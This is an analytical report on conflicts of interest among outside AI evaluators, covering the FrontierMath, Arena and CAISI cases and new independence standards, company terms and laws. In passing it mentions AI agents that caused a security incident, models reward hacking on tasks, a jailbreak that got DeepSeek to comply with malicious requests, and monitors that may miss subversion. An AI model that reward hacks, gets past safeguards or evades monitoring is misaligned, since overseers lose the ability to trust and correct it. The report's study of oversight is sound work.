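Real markets for advice don't usually collapse so completely. The argument assumes an evaluator that cares greatly about future work, and clients that each hire once and never learn the truth. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when the client also has long-run interests, because the client then benefits from continuing to hire the expert and learning what kind it is. A government that commissioned many evaluations from the same organisation, and re-tested some of them, would have such interests. If officials refuse to use evaluators with suspicious ties, as some in the White House seem inclined to, those evaluators can't earn trust through official work.

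### Does alarm suit the companies?

These examples are based on the assumption that a "dangerous" result is bad news for the company, but Leicht thinks a somewhat frightening one can be good news. A finding that a model can scheme or plan an attack is also evidence that the model is clever, which supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI. Journalists make little distinction between a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests and one that misbehaves in half, so an evaluator gets nearly the same headline from a rare result. If alarming results lead to no restrictions, the company gets the publicity with little downside, so an evaluator could be both alarmist and captured by the company.

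Parts of the Hugging Face report would fit this account. METR described agents that divided up work, recruited volunteers and together achieved things that METR thought no single agent could have. That description would frighten a reader who worried about AI and might impress an investor.

But the incident was also a security failure that harmed another company, and OpenAI would have had less damaging ways to advertise its models. METR also worried in its footnote that its inquiry might discourage companies from inviting investigators, which would make little sense if METR thought companies welcomed alarming reports. Leicht's argument is mainly about findings on what models can do. He thinks findings on what they tend to do are harder to turn into publicity, and the Hugging Face report contains both kinds.

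Leicht gives examples of results that could have helped companies but doesn't compare them with results the companies played down. One could test his claim by looking at which outside findings companies feature in their system cards. If he is right, companies should give more space to alarming results about abilities than to equally alarming results about safeguards. The test would require the evaluators' full reports, including those the companies left out.

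Leicht also sees a political problem in who pays for this work. Many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the funders of creating demand for their own grantees. He proposes separating evaluation from advocacy. Evaluators would sell a technical service and stay out of the debate over when the law should require it. Their clients would be governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry. That separation would be difficult for METR, which had publicly called for investigations like the one it then carried out at OpenAI.

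## Evaluators with a stake in the ranking: FrontierMath, Arena and US tests of Chinese models

Even the clients Leicht favours may care about an evaluation's result, because many of the best-known evaluations rank models against one another. A company that pays for a benchmark hopes to do well on it, and a government may want its own country's companies to rank first.

### A benchmark that OpenAI owned

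FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch revealed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch didn't mention at first that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also had most of the answers. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch soon set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and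 publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most thought only Epoch would use their work.

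Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors. It defended the results by pointing to a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have privately tested many versions of a model on the problems and announced the best score, though no public evidence shows that it did.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it has tested o3 on a held-back set of problems. Some readers assumed that this set already existed, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that it didn't.

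In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI may have allowed its version more computing time, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

A fairer check would compare one model's scores on the 50 held-back problems and on the other 250. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that has benefited from OpenAI's access should do worse on the held-back ones. But with only 50 held-back problems, a model whose true score is 25% would need an unfair advantage of about 20 percentage points for the comparison to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. OpenAI also gets the text of the held-back problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

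Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. OpenAI kept ownership of the problems and commissioned harder ones. Epoch has since received a large general-support grant, in October 2026, which should make it easier to turn down a sponsor who wants secrecy.

### Twenty-seven entries and one published score

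Arena is a leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to Contrary Research, researchers at UC Berkeley started it. Visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the best. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

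This raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. Take a model whose true score is 1200, and suppose that luck in the voting makes its measured score either 1190 or 1210, with equal chances. One entry averages 1200. With two entries, both come out low only a quarter of the time, so the better one averages

¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205.

With five entries, the best averages 1209.4. Luck in real voting follows something closer to a bell curve, so there is no ceiling at 1210 and the best score keeps rising. If the standard deviation is still 10 points, the average gain is:

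| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

A model that gains 20 points goes from winning 50% of votes against a previously equal opponent to winning 53%. That is a small change, but models near the top of the leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

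Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped and that the difference was therefore ordinary noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of 10 or 11, so two copies of a model would often differ by 17 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits such noise when it publishes only its best result.

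Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report two inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from 20. Luck alone would produce those gains only if its standard deviation were 65 points in the first case or 27 in the second. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 5 points for that estimate, and a smaller figure is what one would expect with more votes per model.

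Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new people vote, and that any large gain must come from a better model. Suppose that Meta's 27 versions differed in quality with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that luck in the voting added random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best measured score would be about 36 points above average. About 25 of those points would reflect real quality and would remain however many new people voted, while the other 11 would disappear.

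The 25 points measure success with Arena's voters, so how much they are worth is a separate question. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test, but helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment didn't measure scores on the leaderboard itself. Some users also doubted the rankings. The Decoder describes an expert who found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use when Arena ranked it much lower.

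Both sides had something to gain. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could enter as many versions as Arena's capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories, so they believed that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

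They asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private entries. Arena agreed to say more clearly when it retires a model. It also agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 people had voted after the release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and still gain about 15 points in the example above. Arena kept its rule of publishing results only for models the public can use, so a company could still hide the scores of its weaker entries. Arena issued a revised *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) about a month after the paper appeared.

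Despite the dispute, the new company behind the leaderboard raised $100 million in May 2025, weeks after the paper, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, and in January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena now has paying customers among the companies it ranks, like a rating agency paid by issuers. But strangers cast the votes, so an employee can't simply write down a higher score. Arena would have to favour a client through its rules, such as how many private entries it allows or how often it shows a model to voters.

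### Washington's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In August 2025, a letter from the U.S. Senate (2025) asked the Commerce Secretary to look for backdoors and other vulnerabilities in Chinese models. CAISI therefore knew what some of its readers expected before it published anything.

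It reported on DeepSeek that September, comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's for similar work.

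NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. A congressman hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a political "hit piece". He says he develops models without safety restrictions, so he has a stake too. He objected that some of the benchmarks were secret, that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias, and that it had blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers and running the model on one's own computer. He also complained that CAISI had ignored other open models, which anyone can download. This is only partly fair, because one of the four American models,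 OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that the tests left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, which had just come out.

The politics is much easier to see in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement than in CAISI's measurements. Two later CAISI reports, whose web pages don't quote him, contain findings that don't suit a story of American dominance. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open model yet and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, though it trailed in hacking and software. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, roughly the reverse of its earlier finding on cost.

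The May report attracted attention for a different number. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind. To combine nine benchmarks into one score, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

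On the rescaled version of this measure, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. At a difficulty where V4 solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93%.

V4's disadvantage came from particular tests. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the six well-known public benchmarks. On the other three, which were either non-public or built by CAISI, it trailed by 14 to 17 points:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
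|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (built by CAISI) | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software between languages (built by CAISI, non-public) | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (built by the ARC Prize Foundation, non-public) | 63% | 46% |

The explanation more charitable to CAISI is that DeepSeek tuned its model for well-known tests, or that their answers leaked into its training data. In that case, non-public tests are the better guide. A less charitable explanation is that CAISI's mix of subjects favours American strengths. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight. Two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks made up 40% of the total. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked them to fit V4's scores, but it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were already known to lead. But the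 abstract reasoning puzzles, on which V4 did worst relative to Opus 4.6, came from an organisation outside the government.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart showed the gap between the US and China widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding fairly steady. But CAISI judged the next strong Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to be similar to an American model released only six months before it, which doesn't suggest that the gap was widening or that CAISI was determined to show that it was.

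Artificial Analysis also agrees with CAISI about the order of the Chinese models. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives Artificial Analysis's scores as 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 51 for GLM-5.2 and 57 for Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 above V4, and it placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 on hacking.

Hacking tests produced the sharpest apparent disagreement. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested whether models could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the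 top American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Both results can be true, because finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. UK AISI's involvement makes a purely American slant less likely.

It isn't obvious which finding officials in Washington want. Lutnick wanted to hear that Chinese models were far behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants to limit their use, warned in November that their near-frontier performance was driving American businesses to adopt them, and that ordinary evaluations might miss their risks. A finding that the models are weak but dangerous would please both, and the September 2025 report came close to that. By July 2026, CAISI (2026) had reported that GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models it had tested, which helps neither argument.

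Stronger evidence of political influence is that the administration reportedly ordered CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue, and praised it for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones (Budd, 2026).

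Those comparisons continued after the reported order. NIST's list of the centre's work since then includes reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the later GLM-5.3, but no new evaluation devoted to an American model. American models appear in these reports mainly as a standard of comparison. There may be sound security reasons for keeping tests of unreleased American models secret. But even if each report is honest, a reader who sees only the published ones will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

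The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. As of early November it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that former officials told the Associated Press its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. According to the story, critics feared this could lead to altered or muted findings. The story also says the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping given the reports on Chinese models.

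### How long each audience took to object

Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI became a scandal about ten weeks after FrontierMath's launch. Arena's private testing continued for at least a year after it published its policy, and it took a competitor with records of two million votes to expose it. Lutnick's statement was in the announcement, so CAISI's critics had nothing to uncover.

How quickly people objected doesn't explain how much each evaluator changed. Epoch conceded fastest, probably because it had offended the mathematicians it needed for its next set of problems. Arena added labels but kept its private tests. It depends on visitors, who lose almost nothing if a score is 20 points too high, and on AI companies, some of which benefited from the practice.

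CAISI described its methods more clearly in 2026 than in its first announcement, but there is no evidence that criticism prompted the change. The administration funds CAISI and gives it permission to publish, so a bad reputation among independent developers does it little harm. Budd, one of its defenders in Congress, could argue for more publication, but the order to stop publishing had not come from anyone who doubted CAISI's accuracy.

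## Standards, company terms and laws on evaluator independence

Outsiders learned the terms behind FrontierMath and Arena's private tests only after somebody complained. Since December 2025, evaluators, AI companies and legislators have begun to set such terms in advance. Their rules differ on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what other business the evaluator and the company may do together, who controls publication and who checks the evaluator's work.

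### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum and also evaluates AI models. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Under AEF-1, the company whose model is being tested may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator may have some weaker ties, such as a competing AI company owning shares in it, but must disclose them.

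Bak-Coleman tried the checklist on real cases and found gaps. One of its questions is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. METR answered no for its November assessment of Anthropic, though one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, so the fault is in the checklist question, which covers only current work. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in that report's checklist.

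Scientific journals routinely handle the second case. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A question like that would have revealed the former employee's past job, but revealing the job talks would have required a question about the future. Neither case shows that anyone slanted a finding.

The Forum's open letter of September 2026, which now has over 200 signatories by Transluce's count, is stricter. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Under their proposal, a company could redact a report only temporarily and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy or public safety. Evaluators could also talk directly to the company's board.

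The letter's signatories want each company to embed more than one organisation and let them say publicly where they disagree. This is the letter's main safeguard against a bad evaluator, and it would help most if two evaluators measured the same thing. If one tests for biological risks and the other for deception, they may have nothing to disagree about. The letter doesn't call for anyone to re-test evaluators' findings.

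The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including continued funding after an unflattering report and limits on lawsuits. Loss of access is harder to prevent. For example, when Anthropic left UK AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was retaliating. A contract covering several future models would be easier to enforce than a ban on retaliation, because nobody would have to prove the company's motive.

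Several signatories lead organisations that do evaluation work, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The signatories are asking every frontier company to take in more evaluators, which would create more work for those organisations. Leicht's advice to keep evaluation separate from advocacy applies here too, even if the proposed conditions are sensible.

### What the companies agreed to

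In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

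Losing the veto matters less if a company can still remove the evidence for a conclusion it can't block, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment. Under the open letter's terms, Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions, since intellectual property is a permitted reason, but they would have expired.

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut).

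| | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions | No agreed reporting standard yet | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |

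OpenAI's approval of individual staff is meant to catch security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check who will see its secrets, but OpenAI could also use this power to reject a known critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling why someone was rejected. If Transluce published how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected, readers would at least know whether OpenAI had used the power.

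Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so this restriction covers the findings they are least able to check. Transluce will send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on the report, but Transluce can't build a public reputation on findings that only the committee has seen, so for those findings the opinions of people connected to OpenAI matter most to it.

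Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has similar rights. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

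Suppose employees make ten important statements to Apollo, six reassuring and four troubling, and OpenAI attests only to the reassuring ones. A report containing just those six would mislead readers even if every word were true. If Apollo adds that OpenAI declined to confirm four others, readers will suspect the worst, which gives OpenAI an incentive to confirm any statement that is less bad than readers would imagine. This incentive is weaker when OpenAI has innocent reasons to decline, such as protecting a trade secret, because readers can't tell why it declined.

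OpenAI also wants companies to have time to fix problems before evaluators publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable when others could exploit the flaw. But if the report describes only the repaired system, the evaluator gets no credit for finding the flaw, and readers can't tell how often the company's own tests miss flaws. A report that included both the original finding and the repair would avoid both problems.

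NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. Because Transluce hopes for this second, deeper look, it has some reason to keep its first report polite.

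### A consultancy, a rival's investment and a monitoring product

Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, is the hardest case for the open letter's rules. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice UK AISI's budget.

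Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. An alarming report by Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt its consultants' sales. This partnership would almost certainly count as "other significant commercial business" under the open letter and rule Accenture out.

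Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better arrangement than paying Accenture directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pooled funding would remove the evaluation fee as a source of pressure, but Accenture would still want to sell services based on Claude. Income from other services created the same problem for credit rating agencies.

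Defenders of hiring a firm like Accenture usually say it has staff, security procedures and experience of how businesses use AI that a nonprofit with a few dozen employees can't match. Separating evaluators' pay and promotion from consulting sales would reduce the conflict of interest, though the evaluators and consultants would still work for the same firm.

Goodfire has a conflict of interest because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it is now embedded at OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. If Anthropic still owns shares, it might gain from a Goodfire report that embarrassed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar the arrangement. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected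 recommendations.

OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal makes it less likely that Goodfire is simply hoping to please OpenAI, but it might attract another such offer. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. If so, it is unclear how the open letter's ban on other business would apply, because the evaluation is itself business with OpenAI.

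Apollo Research advertises its monitoring software, Watcher, at the top of the page announcing its OpenAI pilot. The open letter would rule Apollo out if OpenAI became a large customer, but Apollo would have a conflict of interest even if OpenAI never bought Watcher. One of Apollo's tasks is to find out whether signs of subversion in a model's reasoning would be detectable. If Apollo reported that existing monitoring misses a lot, other companies would also have more reason to buy better monitoring.

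Selling to OpenAI would give Apollo a reason to report reassuring results, while selling to everyone else would give it a reason to report alarming ones. A rule that covers only business with the company being evaluated would miss the incentive to alarm. Apollo could address that incentive by having another organisation, preferably one that sells no monitoring software, re-test its claims about detectability. Its scientists may also have built a product because they had found a real problem, as founders often do.

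### Rules about the test itself

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how to run and report an evaluation but doesn't discuss fees, conflicts of interest or editorial control. It does call for details that reports often leave out, which limits some of the ways an evaluator could slant a result.

The amount of computing an evaluator allows is one example. In a UK AISI hacking test, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) improved its performance by up to 59%, and the score was still rising at the end. OpenAI wants evaluators to state the budget and, if more effort would still raise the score, to call it a lower bound. An evaluator could still stop early to get a less alarming result, but readers would know that it had stopped early.

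Evaluators must also decide which successes count. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After its reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Someone could have an interest in reporting either estimate without the other. OpenAI wants reports to explain which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much this changed the result.

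The playbook also gives OpenAI some influence over its evaluators' methods. In it, OpenAI asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and it sends them advice on getting the best performance from its models. This should make evaluators less likely to underestimate a model, which is a common error. It also suits OpenAI if Leicht is right that impressive capability results help companies. The playbook does not cover how to evaluate misalignment, where evaluators need more judgment and the studies of forensic psychologists suggest a greater risk of allegiance.

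The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says companies bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the companies decide when and how closely outsiders look. The group lists independence of judgment among the features of a good assessment.

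It also describes how outsiders can repeat a company's own tests. Because a full repeat is expensive, they more often choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Checking results near a threshold seems sensible, since the suspicious readings in Gujarat were just below the legal limit. But if testers know that only borderline results are rechecked, they can avoid a recheck by reporting a score well within the safe range. The Gujarat researchers re-tested readings at random, so testers could not avoid a recheck by reporting a particular number.

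### Illinois, Brussels and Washington

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois has already done so with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

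A legal requirement changes the bargaining between company and evaluator, because a company in Illinois that dislikes its evaluator will have to find another, whereas under a voluntary arrangement it could do without one. But the developer still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, so a reputation for leniency could again be valuable to auditors unless regulators check some of the audits.

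In the European Union, companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk. One exception covers companies that search early but can't find a suitable evaluator. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

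A strict definition of independence could backfire under this code. The field is so small and closely connected that such a definition would disqualify some of the most capable evaluators, and more companies could then truthfully report that they had found nobody suitable. A weaker definition would produce more outside evaluations, but each would deserve less trust. One could avoid part of this trade-off by barring individuals with conflicts from particular decisions, as the heart specialists do, instead of disqualifying whole organisations.

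The US Congress had passed no such law by 4 December 2026. That week, Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audits could continue.

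Schiff's bill would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Approval would turn many vague judgments into a yes-or-no decision worth a great deal of money. If that decision depended on fixed thresholds, evaluators' results might bunch just within them, as pollution readings did in Gujarat. Fixed thresholds would also make the bunching easier to detect.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so companies could not choose their evaluators or threaten to stop paying them. Political pressure would remain, though. All three bills would put the regulator in the department that houses CAISI, and the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. A government evaluator would need its own guarantee that it could publish unwelcome findings.

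Companies are also trying to shape these laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden much state law.

### Levels of assurance and limits on income

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more complete system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They start by observing that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Brundage's co-authors came from 27 other institutions, including the evaluator Apollo Research, so evaluators helped write this proposal too. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* lists independence, clarity, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring among its eight principles.

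Brundage and colleagues' main tool is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit lasts a limited time, relies on limited access and resembles the best outside testing that companies already allow. At level 4, auditors would check a company continuously and thoroughly enough to catch deliberate deception, and their audits might be good enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

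The scale would help readers decide how much weight to give a report. A reader who sees "independently evaluated" in a system card can't currently tell whether the evaluator had three days with a chatbot or three months with the company's internal records. But the levels describe how much an evaluator could examine, and an evaluator with excellent access can still slant its report. Higher levels may also increase the pressure to do so, because they require closer access and an evaluator with more access has more to lose.

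The international ethics code for accountants addresses that pressure more directly by limiting how much of a firm's income can come from one audit client. If a publicly important client supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for five years in a row, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

AI evaluators would struggle to meet that limit. If an evaluator had four frontier companies as clients, each paying the maximum 15%, it would need to get the other 40% of its income elsewhere. If all its income came from equal client fees, it would need at least seven clients. Grants or government contracts could fill the gap, and as in the credit rating example, income the client can't take away would make it easier to report honestly.

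Accenture, by contrast, would pass easily. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it the full $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3%. Yet the people running the evaluation might depend heavily on that one contract. For a firm this large, Anthropic's share of Faculty's income and the contract's effect on the pay of the managers who sign the report would be more informative.

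METR would also pass an income limit, because it takes no fees from AI companies. But an income limit can't measure how much an evaluator depends on companies for access. Evaluators could publish the share of their staff time that relies on each company's permission. That figure would be easy to calculate and harder to explain away than a general statement about strong relationships.

### Narrow audits and empty access

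Some critics doubt that these rules will produce useful evaluations, even from independent evaluators. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT is a civil liberties group and itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

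A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT says it seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audit results for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

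The same thing could happen to frontier AI audits if companies set the scope. An auditor could honestly confirm that a company had followed its own safety policy even though the policy ignored a serious danger, and the public might then trust the company more than it should. OpenAI's inquiry with METR excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR said so clearly, but a short certificate of compliance would give readers less warning of such limits.

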